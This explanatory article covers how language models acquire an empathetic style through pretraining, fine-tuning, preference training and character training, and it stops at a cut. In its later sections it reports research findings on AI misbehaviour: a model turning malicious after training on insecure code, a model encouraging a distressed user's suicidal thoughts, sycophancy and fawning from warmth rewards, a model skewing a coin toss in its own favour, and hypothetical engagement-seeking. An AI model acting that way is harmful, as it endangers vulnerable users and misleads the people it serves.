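# How AI systems learn empathetic communication from human data, and whose values they reflect

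## What does it mean for an AI system to communicate with empathy?

An AI system communicates with empathy when its replies show understanding of and care for the person reading them. Most such systems are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that generate text. People now use them for mental health support and peer counselling, and readers often rate their replies as more empathetic than replies written by people. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of the inner workings of these models, starts from the fact that nobody yet knows what produces this behaviour. It is hard to explain partly because "empathy" covers several different things, and partly because a model in training learns its manner from a great many people at once.

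### The kinds of empathy

Suppose someone types: "Mum went into hospital last night. The last thing I did was shout at her on the phone." An AI system could reply with a condolence: "I'm so sorry. That sounds incredibly hard, and what you're feeling is completely valid." Or it could ask a question and make a suggestion: "Are you worried that the shouting is what she'll remember? The ward may let you ring her this evening."

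The condolence would suit almost any bad news, and someone could write it without noticing the phone call. The question about the shouting depends on a guess that this particular person's fear is mixed with guilt. The guess could be wrong, since the person may still be angry.

Making that guess takes what psychologists call cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person thinks and feels. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as when a friend reads the message and feels some of the dread herself. *Convergent Neural Correlates of Empathy and Anxiety During Socioemotional Processing* describes the cognitive kind as "I understand what you feel" and the affective kind as "I feel what you feel". Empathic concern is wanting things to go better for the other person. Expressed empathy is wording that shows understanding and care, whatever the writer feels, and it is the only one of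 the four that a reader can see directly. The condolence is almost entirely expressed empathy, and its last clause is validation, which means telling people that their feelings are understandable or reasonable.

These definitions are one choice among several. The psychologist Edward Titchener brought "empathy" into English over a century ago to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". *The anatomy of empathy* reports that theorists still do not fully agree on its meaning; some use the word only for the affective part. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson counted eight definitions in current use, according to *An emotion-differentiated perspective on empathy with the emotion specific empathy questionnaire*.

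Empathic concern is the kind of empathy that people most easily confuse with the others, because it usually occurs alongside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also calls it sympathy, gives reasons for distinguishing it. A person can care about someone's suffering without feeling anything like it, since a detached recognition that the other is in need may be enough. A person can also share a feeling so strongly that they have no attention left for the sufferer, which results in self-focused personal distress.

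Batson tested for concern by seeing whether people would suffer to help someone else. In his experiments, participants watched someone receive electric shocks and could offer to take that person's place, but he made it easy for some of them to leave instead. If people help only to end their own discomfort, leaving should end it just as well. Participants in whom he had raised empathic concern were still willing to help. Critics have answered that these participants may have wanted to spare themselves bad memories, so the experiments do not rule out every selfish motive. They do show why a sentence of condolence is weak evidence of concern, since producing one requires very little of a person and almost nothing of a program.

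The confusion over the word "empathy" has carried over into research on AI systems. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes it as a "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. The problem is worst for affective empathy. The term usually means sharing another person's feeling, but *From Encoding to Generation* defines it as the capacity to generate a response that fits the other person's state. A program that feels nothing could meet the second definition but not the first. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it has affective empathy.

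Measurement can also confuse expressed empathy with felt empathy. Many studies score written replies with EPITOME, a scheme that Sharma and colleagues published in 2020. Raters look for emotional reactions (warmth, concern), interpretations (signs that the writer has grasped what the other person is going through) and explorations (questions that invite the person to say more). The condolence would score on emotional reactions, and the question about the shouting would score on interpretations and explorations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, maps emotional reactions onto affective empathy and interpretations onto cognitive empathy. This is convenient for sorting sentences, but raters see only the wording, so a high score for emotional reactions measures expressed empathy and doesn't show whether anyone felt anything. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated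 empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues take empathy to include understanding, "feeling with" and caring. They study how people perceive these when they attribute a reply to an AI or to a human, which is also separate from what the writer had in mind.

### How a language model learns to reply

A language model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. The program adds a likely piece and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers inside the model, and training adjusts those numbers, so nobody has to write a rule for what to say to a person whose mother is in hospital.

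The first stage is pretraining. Developers train the model to predict each next piece of text in a huge collection, most of it written by people. They use its errors to adjust the model's parameters slightly so that its predictions improve. At this stage, the model can continue either a letter of condolence or a cruel forum thread, because the collection contains both.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, people or other models compare replies to the same message, and the model learns to produce replies like the preferred one more often. Developers repeat and mix these steps, so they don't always happen in this order.

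The material that teaches a model how to talk to a distressed person therefore comes in several forms.

| Teaching material | An instance close to the hospital message | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | A forum thread where strangers console someone whose father is ill | People writing for other people |
| Example replies | A model answer to a frightened relative | Labellers, developers, or another language model |
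| Comparisons between replies | A verdict that the question about the shouting beats the condolence | Labellers, or a model working from instructions |
| Written rules | "Acknowledge distress before giving practical advice" | The developer |
| User ratings | A thumbs-up from someone who received the condolence | Users |

When another model supplies the examples, humans contribute only the instructions. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) contains a prompt for improving the cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy of an existing reply. The new reply should average 28 words and not exceed 97. The prompt defines affective empathy as the ability to experience another person's emotions. Rewriting a reply cannot give anyone that ability, so the exercise can improve only the wording and the interpretation of the situation that the wording requires.

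Three groups count as trainers here: the developers who set the rules, the labellers (people paid to write or compare replies), and the users whose ratings go into training. All three help determine how the assistant should answer, though with unequal freedom. A labeller usually works from the developer's guidelines, so when they prefer one reply to another, they may be applying their own taste, the company's policy, or both. A user who clicks a thumbs-up may like the advice, the tone, or simply getting an answer at two in the morning.

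The people who wrote the pretraining text are a separate group from the trainers. A woman who consoled a stranger on a forum in 2011 probably had no idea that her words would become training material, and she never saw or approved a model's replies. Her habits of speech may still reach the model, along with those of everyone else whose writing was collected, and the trainers then strengthen some of these habits and weaken others. If a chatbot's manner seems to belong to one country or social class, the cause could be the text or the trainers' judgments, and a developer who wanted to change it would need to know which.

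### ELIZA

Computers produced empathetic wording long before language models existed, and at first one person wrote it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the program ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program followed hand-written rules, which the paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes in detail.

ELIZA scanned a typed sentence for keywords, tried to fit the sentence to a template attached to the highest-ranked keyword, and built an answer out of the pieces. Any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" could get the reply "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH meant. "Everybody" outranked "I", so "I know everybody laughed at me" could get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". If a sentence had no keyword, ELIZA printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or a transformed version of something the user had typed earlier.

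That last trick produced the most impressive line in the published conversation, one that looks like a therapist's insight. The user has been describing a father who is afraid of everybody, then types only "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend made them come here. The user had mentioned the boyfriend near the start, and a rule for sentences containing "my" had stored the remark for a moment when the program found no keyword.

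The keywords and templates formed a script separate from the program. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client take the lead. Weizenbaum chose the setting because a psychiatrist can say "Tell me about boats" without anyone concluding that he knows nothing about boats. When the user in the published conversation mentioned her mother, the program printed "Tell me more about your family", which required only the word "my" followed by a word the script listed as a family member. Sixty years later, a team got the original code running again. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the program, using a corrected copy of the 1966 script, matched the published dialogue in all but two places.

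Even such a small script reflected Weizenbaum's opinions. Weizenbaum (1966) pointed out that the rule turning "Everybody hates me" into "Can you think of anyone in particular" rests on a specific hypothesis about the world, that people who say "everybody" usually have a particular person in mind. The hypothesis was his, and anyone who read the script could find it and dispute it. The same is true of the line "I am sorry to hear you are depressed", which is expressed empathy in the strict sense.

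People took to ELIZA. Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that his secretary had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He explained that users assume a conversational partner has reasons for what he says and supply those reasons themselves, which preserves their sense that someone is listening. In 1976 he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*). The tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program because of its output is now called the "ELIZA effect".

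The evidence from the 1960s is thin, though. Weizenbaum offered an anecdote and remarked that some subjects were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he didn't say how many. He also told users beforehand to imagine they were talking to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role, and he noted that the responses deteriorated quickly when they left it. So the early reports mix real belief with play-acting he had asked for. His daughter Miriam raised a different objection in a 2019 interview. She thought the story about the secretary showed a person who needed an outlet for her feelings, and that her father had missed this.

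Historians also disagree about what ELIZA was for. According to *Smithsonian*, Weizenbaum set out to demonstrate technical capacity and was surprised by how people reacted. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA from the start as a platform for studying how people interpret machines. He relies on the title of the 1966 paper and on a signed outline from the archives, which discusses people who believe the other party understands them when it has grasped only a fragment. Weizenbaum never ran such studies, so this remains an interpretation of his intentions.

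Shrager also contrasts ELIZA, whose script had an author, with present-day language models, whose "script" comes from processing enormous quantities of text, usually collected from the web. He added that language models handle a change of direction in conversation about as badly as ELIZA did. That claim has become less accurate, but the contrast in origin still holds. A reader of the DOCTOR script can find the rule behind any consoling line and name the man who wrote it. Nobody can do this for a line from a language model, because the pattern behind it is spread over a vast set of numbers, and forum posters, labellers, a company's policy staff and users may all have contributed to it.

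### Three questions about a reply

It was clear that ELIZA understood nothing, because Weizenbaum had published its rules. Whether a language model understands anything is an open question, and it needs to be kept separate from two others that people tend to ask along with it.

Whether an AI system communicates with empathy can be divided into three questions. The first is whether the reply reads as empathetic. Readers can settle that by rating it, and ELIZA's lines might have done reasonably well. The second is whether the reply rests on understanding. *From Encoding to Generation* treats this as a question of whether the model represents the user's emotional state and uses that representation in its answer, or reproduces the surface statistics of kind language. Ratings can't distinguish between the two. A better test is to change the facts in the user's message, for example so that the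 mother was the one who shouted, and see whether the reply changes in the right way. The third is whether the reply serves the person who receives it, which requires finding out what happened to them afterwards.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same reply. The condolence about the hospital requires no understanding of the situation, but it may be all that a tired person wants to hear that night. The question about the shouting requires more understanding, but the same person may find it prying. It may also lead to a phone call that mends things, or to one that the mother is too ill to take. Weizenbaum and his colleagues already disagreed about whether a good outcome was enough. In his 1976 book, he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, attacked the book and wrote that using programs as psychotherapists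 would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum still objected years later, calling computerised psychiatry "an obscene idea".

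## How does training turn human text into an empathetic style?

ELIZA printed "I am sorry to hear you are depressed" because Weizenbaum had put the line in a script. A language model learns to offer condolences through several stages of training. Pretraining scores it on predicting what people wrote, supervised fine-tuning on copying chosen examples, and preference training on producing replies that somebody likes.

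### Pretraining

During pretraining, the score depends only on how much probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, training tries to lower this loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to token t given the tokens before it. If the model assigned the true next token a probability of 1/4, that token adds ln 4, about 1.39, to the sum. A probability of 1/2 would add about 0.69.

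A model can lower its loss by using information about emotion, even though the loss formula has no term for it. For example, a forum post might read, "Mum went into hospital last night. The last thing I did was shout at her on the phone. I feel so". A model that has only learned which words tend to follow "I feel so" will spread its probability over "tired", "happy", "alone" and many others, while a model that also uses the shouting can put more on "guilty" and will do better on average. Emotion also helps to predict a stranger's reply. People write one thing to someone who feels guilty and another to someone who is still angry, so a good prediction depends on the poster's feelings and on what sort of person is replying.

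Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) argues that keeping track of emotions helps a model predict text, since an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend this argument to beliefs and motives. In their example, a base model, which has only been pretrained, completes a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants the job himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know.

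The argument shows that tracking emotion helps a model predict text, but it doesn't show that a particular model does it. A model can predict a lot from simple cues. For example, the words "hospital" and "Mum" will predict "so sorry to hear that" without any information about the phone call. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) provides some direct evidence from probes, which are simple classifiers that read information out of a model's internal activity. Probes for emotion worked as well on base models as on versions trained to follow instructions, so whatever they detect comes from pretraining.

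The pretraining text contains cruel writers as well as kind ones, so the model's reply depends on whom it is predicting. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats a base model as a mixture over possible authors, which can be written like this:

p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(author | conversation) × p(reply | conversation, author)

The sum includes every kind of author consistent with the conversation. After the hospital message, a consoling author is likely on a support forum, while a mocking one is likely on a forum where people mock each other.

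Developers can therefore get a rough assistant without changing the model. Marks and colleagues describe an early method from 2021, in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's message, and the base model continued in the same style. Much of the empathetic style is already available in the base model, and later training has to make it the default.

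### Imitating example replies

Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same loss as pretraining, but the text now consists of conversations that the developer has chosen. Developers usually count only the errors in predicting the assistant's turns. The model's habits move towards those of whoever wrote the example replies.

Many researchers working on empathy used two datasets. Rashkin and colleagues released EmpatheticDialogues in 2019, with about 25,000 short conversations between paid online crowdworkers. One worker received one of 32 emotion words, described a time they had felt that way, and then talked about it. The other worker, the listener, replied without seeing the word or the description. The listeners had no training in counselling.

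In 2021, Liu and colleagues released ESConv, which was much smaller than EmpatheticDialogues, at roughly a thousand conversations, and had stricter instructions. Crowdworkers who wanted to play the supporter had to study a framework adapted from a theory of counselling skills and pass a test on it. The framework moves from exploring the problem to comforting the person and then to suggesting action. Supporters also marked which strategy each message used, such as restating the problem or sharing an experience of their own. A model that imitates ESConv therefore learns one school's idea of how support should go, whereas EmpatheticDialogues teaches it how strangers respond to each other's anecdotes.

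Training a present-day model to imitate human replies can lower its scores for emotional intelligence. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the human replies in EmpatheticDialogues. Its overall score on EQ-Bench3, an emotional intelligence benchmark graded by another language model, fell from 60.1 to 38.2 out of 100, and its warmth score fell from 10.4 to 5.4 out of 20. When they fine-tuned the original model on replies by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead, it scored 58.8 overall, and its warmth score rose slightly to 11.2.

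Wang and colleagues blame the human replies, which they call noisy and uneven in emotional competence. They may be right, but the grader was also a language model. A crowdworker's "Oh no, I hope she's ok!" is likely to score lower than a paragraph that names and acknowledges the feeling, even if a friend would be happy with the short reply. The experiment can't distinguish poor human empathy from a model's preference for text like its own.

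Language models now write many of the example replies, as in the rewriting exercise in *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models*. For their own method, Wang and colleagues take prompts from EmpatheticDialogues, but they keep only the first message of each conversation and don't train on the human listener's answer. GPT-4o expanded one of these messages, a memory of watching fireworks with a best friend, into a story about Sarah, a 29-year-old marketing specialist who has since drifted apart from that friend.

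### Preference training and the 70% example

From the labellers' comparisons, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each reply a number r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The reward model predicts that labellers will choose each of two replies half the time if their rewards are equal, and that a larger gap makes them more likely to choose the reply with the higher reward. The developer adjusts the model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible.

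Suppose labellers compare the two replies to the hospital message. Seven out of ten prefer the condolence, with its "what you're feeling is completely valid", and three prefer the question about the shouting. A reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, produces this 70% preference.

Next, the developer trains the language model to write replies with high rewards. Chasing reward alone can ruin a model, since it may find odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. So the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β (beta) multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best the model can then do is:

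new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

With only two replies, this is easy to check. If p is the probability of the condolence, raising p slightly increases the expected reward at a rate of 0.85, the reward gap between them. It also increases the penalty at a rate of β times the difference between the current and starting log odds. Training should stop where the two rates are equal, which gives new odds = starting odds × exp(0.85/β).

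If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and β is 1, the new odds are 7 to 3, so the condolence appears 70% of the time, matching the labellers' split. If β is 0.2 instead, the odds are 7/3 raised to the fifth power, or about 69 to 1, and the condolence appears about 98.6% of the time.

| Value of β | Condolence after training, starting at 50% | Condolence after training, starting at 10% |
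| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 37.7% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 88.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

Training turns a majority preference into a nearly uniform habit. Three in ten labellers preferred the question, but at β = 0.2 a user would get it in about one in seventy conversations. No labeller asked for this uniformity. Labellers who like the condolence in one comparison might be tired of it by the fifth time, but they can't express that by comparing two single replies.

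The formula also doesn't record who disagreed. Everyone might find the question better on three days out of ten, or the same 30% of labellers might prefer it every time because people in their families show care by asking. Both cases give a gap of 0.85 and train the model in the same way.

This idealised calculation assumes two possible replies, a reward model that has learned the gap perfectly, and training that reaches the optimum. In practice, a model chooses among an enormous number of replies, the reward model extrapolates from comparisons about other messages, and developers stop training early or mix in other objectives, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts for any product.

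The direction of the effect fits what researchers have observed. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites several studies in which post-trained models gave much the same output even when prompted to answer as different kinds of people. But the penalty may not be the cause. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, developers use post-training to get predictable answers in one consistent voice, so they want some of the uniformity.

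### Rewarding empathy on purpose

Ordinary preference training rewards empathy only when labellers happen to prefer it. Some researchers now reward it directly. An early system, Partner (2021), used small language models trained to score the empathy of a reply. Wang and colleagues' method, PERM, splits the score among the people in the conversation. It draws on a 1981 theory by the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, who described empathy as a cycle in which one person takes in another's experience and expresses that understanding, and the other person receives it.

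In PERM training, a model writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini follows written instructions to give three scores from 1 to 5. "Resonation" measures how accurately the analysis identifies the user's feelings and needs. "Expression" measures the tone and wording of the reply. "Reception" is GPT-4o-mini's estimate, from the user's perspective, of how the reply would feel.

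PERM rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 and combines them with a harmonic mean, which punishes a low score in any one of them:

empathy reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

The ordinary average of scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.67, but their harmonic mean is only 0.42. A beautifully worded reply that would leave the user unmoved therefore scores low. A fourth score comes from an imagined bystander, who checks whether the reply is clear, accurate and useful and is told to give no credit for emotional expressiveness alone. PERM subtracts half the gap between this score and full marks.

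The marking instructions contain specific opinions about good manners. They give 2 points for expression to phrases such as "It is valid to feel...", which they compare to the language of a well-trained customer service agent. The condolence about the hospital would probably also score 2. A score of 5 requires language that could come from a great novel. Whoever wrote these instructions influenced the model's taste as labellers do in ordinary preference training, and perhaps more, since the judge applies the same opinions thousands of times.

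PERM raised the Qwen model's EQ-Bench3 score from 60.1 to 66.6, while a general-purpose reward model trained on ordinary preferences raised it to 62.3. Wang and colleagues then removed PERM's component scores one at a time. Without the resonation score, which marks the analysis, PERM also reached only 62.3, so its advantage over the general-purpose model depended on that score. Removing the expression score barely changed the result (66.2). Removing the bystander score raised the mark for warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but lowered the mark for combining emotional understanding with practical help from 13.4 to 12.5. When the bystander score had little weight or was removed, the model drifted during training towards fawning replies that didn't deal with the problem.

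Language models graded the language models in all of these results, which makes the user study important. Sixty-eight people compared pairs of replies without knowing which system had written them. The headline figure is a 70% preference for PERM, but the separate comparisons vary. Against the untrained model, PERM won 62.5% of the time on empathy for situations from EmpatheticDialogues and 68.8% for the harder ones from EQ-Bench3. Against the general reward model, its win rate on empathy for EmpatheticDialogues was exactly 50%, so readers showed no overall preference, even though PERM had trained on this kind of message. Its best result against the general reward model was 72.2%, for handling the EQ-Bench3 situations well overall. The participants were also judging replies to other people's troubles, which were often invented.

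One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to judge such replies. A mother called Emily writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The untrained model answers with "how wonderful". The PERM model calls the moment "a little bittersweet", suggests a candle or a book, and tells her that she deserves this peace. Wang and colleagues count this as insight into a tired mother's hidden feelings, since the scenario calls the quiet moment "rare". But Emily didn't say she was tired. She might feel understood, or she might wonder why the chatbot saw something sad in a pleasant moment.

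RLVER, which a different team published in 2025, trains a model through conversations with another language model that plays a person with a problem. The simulated person's feedback becomes the reward. PERM trains on single replies, so RLVER is closer to how people use chatbots, where the harm from a clumsy first answer may not appear until the third message. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, RLVER scored 61.8 on EQ-Bench3, just above the untrained model. However, they used the finished RLVER model without retraining it on their own data, so the comparison does not show which kind of reward is better.

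### Character training

Developers also train models to have a general character, hoping that the right manner will follow in situations they didn't foresee. Companies do this routinely but publish little about it. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists character training among the methods that are essential at leading laboratories but poorly established in the academic literature. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls the company's efforts to shape its models' characters "more of an art than a science".

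In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version of character training. They wrote a short "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven characters. The humorous character's constitution, for example, includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The "loving" character is a gentle assistant that validates feelings and offers kind, hopeful support. The others include a sarcastic character and one that gives deliberately harmful advice.

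The first round of training uses comparisons that no human has judged. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model being trained answers the same prompts in its usual way. The in-character answer is always treated as the preferred one, and the small model learns from the pairs by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred replies without a separate reward model. Maiya and colleagues set this method's own β to 0.1 and added further terms to keep training stable.

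In the second round, the model writes 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts makes the character more stable. To test this, the researchers had the original model answer a question, then asked the trained model to "tell me more" and used a classifier to check whether the follow-up was in character. For the small Llama model, the classifier's score rose from 0.79 after the first round to 0.95 after the second, where 1 is perfect.

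Character training can also make different models more alike. Maiya and colleagues had each of their three small models choose between pairs of traits from a list of about 150, then ranked the traits by how often the model chose them. Before training, the models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average. After training on the "loving" constitution, a page of text written by a few researchers, they correlated at 0.87. The new training had replaced many of the trait preferences left by each company's earlier training.

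The researchers compared "loving" with "flourishing", a character that tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. Both became less arrogant, but the "flourishing" model moved further from sycophancy, while the "loving" one became gentler and more contemplative. Two constitutions that both sound kind can therefore contain different ideas of what kindness requires. All these trait measurements used GLM 4.5 Air as the judge, the same model that had taught the characters. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters. Their models were also small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters each.

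### The assistant as a character drawn from human text

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose the persona selection model to explain why ten sentences about a character can change a model's behaviour in situations the sentences don't mention. They credit the general idea to earlier writers. In their account, the model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

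The best evidence offered for the view that training favours a kind of character comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests. The model also began to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common as skills, but a person who quietly sabotages a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, and on this view the training made the model favour that kind of character. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, the model did not begin to express a wish to harm people, because writing the code was just following instructions.

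The account implies that rewarding a model for a condolence such as "what you're feeling is completely valid" makes it more likely to act like the sort of person who says that, including that person's other habits. An Oxford experiment found that training models for warmth also made them more sycophantic, which is consistent with this account.

It's less clear who that person is. A therapist might say it, but so might a call-centre worker or an acquaintance who wants the conversation to end. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a commentary on the account, says that most laboratories specified cheerful, friendly and inoffensive behaviour and left the base model to infer what sort of person acts that way. It concludes that the result talks in a customer service voice. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but the same comparison appears in PERM's marking instructions.

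In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models represent their assistant character. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the model's activity as its ordinary assistant. The result was a direction, the Assistant Axis, which measures how assistant-like the model currently is. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding some of this direction to its internal activity while it writes.

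Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant, using a direction found in finished assistants, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Although the base models had no assistant training, steering made their completions more likely to describe supportive professions, including therapists and consultants, and friendly, kind or helpful people. Much of the helpful manner therefore seems to come from people in the pretraining text whose job was to help.

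The roles closest to the Assistant on the main axis were evaluators, reviewers and consultants, so it is not mainly a comforter. In Qwen, one of the three models, a separate dimension ran from caregivers and counsellors to hackers and spies, with the default assistant in the middle. Different companies had evidently settled on different versions of the professional helper. The Llama model's default was closest to traits such as patient and supportive, while the Gemma model's was closest to calm and methodical.

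Emotional conversations can pull a model out of this character. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The assistants stayed in character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability were among the triggers. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, the Llama model drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far its internal activity could move along the axis prevented this. If the finding carries over to larger commercial models, their trained manner is least reliable with emotionally vulnerable users, who need it most.

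There are good reasons to doubt that the persona account is complete. The evidence about empathy is particularly hard to interpret because Anthropic's *The persona selection model* says the company trains its assistant, Claude, to respond warmly and empathetically. Warm replies could therefore come from direct training as much as from an inherited character. Expressions of frustration or panic are better evidence of such a character, since developers have little reason to train for them.

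The account can also explain too much. Marks and colleagues attribute mistakes that no person would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a model that tries to portray a humanlike character but lacks the ability. That may be true, but if humanlike behaviour supports the theory and unhumanlike behaviour counts as a failed attempt to be humanlike, little could refute it.

Some of their own results do not fit well with the view that the model merely portrays the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base version was close to even across many variants of the test. Merely portraying the Assistant would not explain why the model skewed the user's coin toss in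 the Assistant's favour.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) suggests that post-training may shift a model from predicting the Assistant character to acting as it. The paper reports that a post-trained model was much less uncertain than its base version about how to continue after an ambiguous prompt. Its uncertainty rose when the researchers inserted text that departed from the topic it had been heading for, as one would expect if the model had been following its own plan.

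Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, has become a large part of post-training. One commenter on the online essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* objects that this training rewards reasoning unlike anything in human text, and so builds mechanisms that don't come from any human character. Another replies that it also strengthens familiar traits such as diligence, and that developers can keep mixing in character training. Marks and colleagues agree that more post-training could weaken their account, though they had not noticed the account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

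Marks and colleagues also describe the possibility that a model trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters according to which one is holding the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that aim. This matters for empathy rewards because PERM gives its top mark for reception only when the judge imagines a user who is grateful and eager to continue the conversation. PERM trains on single replies, so it doesn't measure whether users continue, but a method that applied the same standard to whole conversations would reward this pursuit of engagement.

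## What do models say when they offer empathy, and how do people receive it?

Language models console people in a very uniform way, as one would expect from preference training. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 replies by people. Most of the models' replies made the same few moves in much the same order, while the people's replies varied far more.

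### Ten tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues wanted a list of comforting tactics that a reader could point to in the text of a reply. They considered "active listening" too vague because it covers both asking a question and repeating what the person said. Three raters went through replies phrase by phrase and revised the list until they had ten tactics.

| Tactic | Code | What the writer does | Possible wording after the hospital message |
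| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional expression | X | Gives their own reaction | "I'm so sorry" |
| Validation | V | Calls the feeling normal or understandable | "Anyone would feel awful" |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the person's situation or feelings | "You keep going back over that call" |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the person's strength or worth | "You're stronger than you think" |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way of seeing the situation | "She knows you were upset, not cruel" |
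| Advice | A | Suggests something to do | "Ring the ward this evening" |
| Information | I | States a fact or names a resource | "Nurses will often pass on a message" |
| Questioning | – | Asks for more | "What did she say before you hung up?" |
| Assistance | – | Offers personal help | "I can drive you there tomorrow" |
| Self-disclosure | – | Tells of a similar experience | "I did the same thing to my dad" |

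The first of their two studies used 101 Reddit posts in which people asked for support. Twenty-seven freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, and three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) answered every post. The second used 1,000 posts and later versions of the same three model families. For human replies, it used the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words under each post.

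In the first study, people and models used about the same number of different tactics in a reply, between five and six on average, but the models kept using the same ones. Each model paraphrased in at least 97% of its replies, validated in at least 90%, and gave advice in at least 89%. The later models gave advice less often (about 55% of replies for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, 81% for Qwen3), but they still paraphrased in at least 95%.

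The models' replies rarely included questions. Questions appeared in 10.9% of replies from Llama 3.1, 5.9% from GPT-4 Turbo and 0.9% from Qwen2.5. Offers of personal help were about as rare, and GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained none. In the first study, none of the models' replies described a personal experience, whereas 17.2% of the freelancers' replies and 68.2% of the Reddit comments did.

Some of these omissions are easy to defend, because a model has no family memories to share and can't drive anyone to a hospital. But a model can ask questions and use the answers. The experiment gave the models only one turn, which may have made questions seem pointless, but a person reading such a reply would still get advice without having been asked for any details.

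### The template

The raters marked which phrase served which purpose, so Gueorguieva and colleagues could turn each reply into a string of letters. If the same tactic appeared twice in a row, they counted it once. They then looked for a regular expression, a formula that describes a family of strings, that would match as many of the models' replies as possible and cover as much of each one as possible. The longest version was:

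`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The sign ^ marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any one of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more times", and a question mark means "once or not at all". So the reply may open with an emotional expression, and then it paraphrases and validates. It may then offer sympathy or encouragement before a stretch of advice, information and more paraphrasing. The rest alternates between comfort and advice.

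Here is a reply to the hospital message with its codes:

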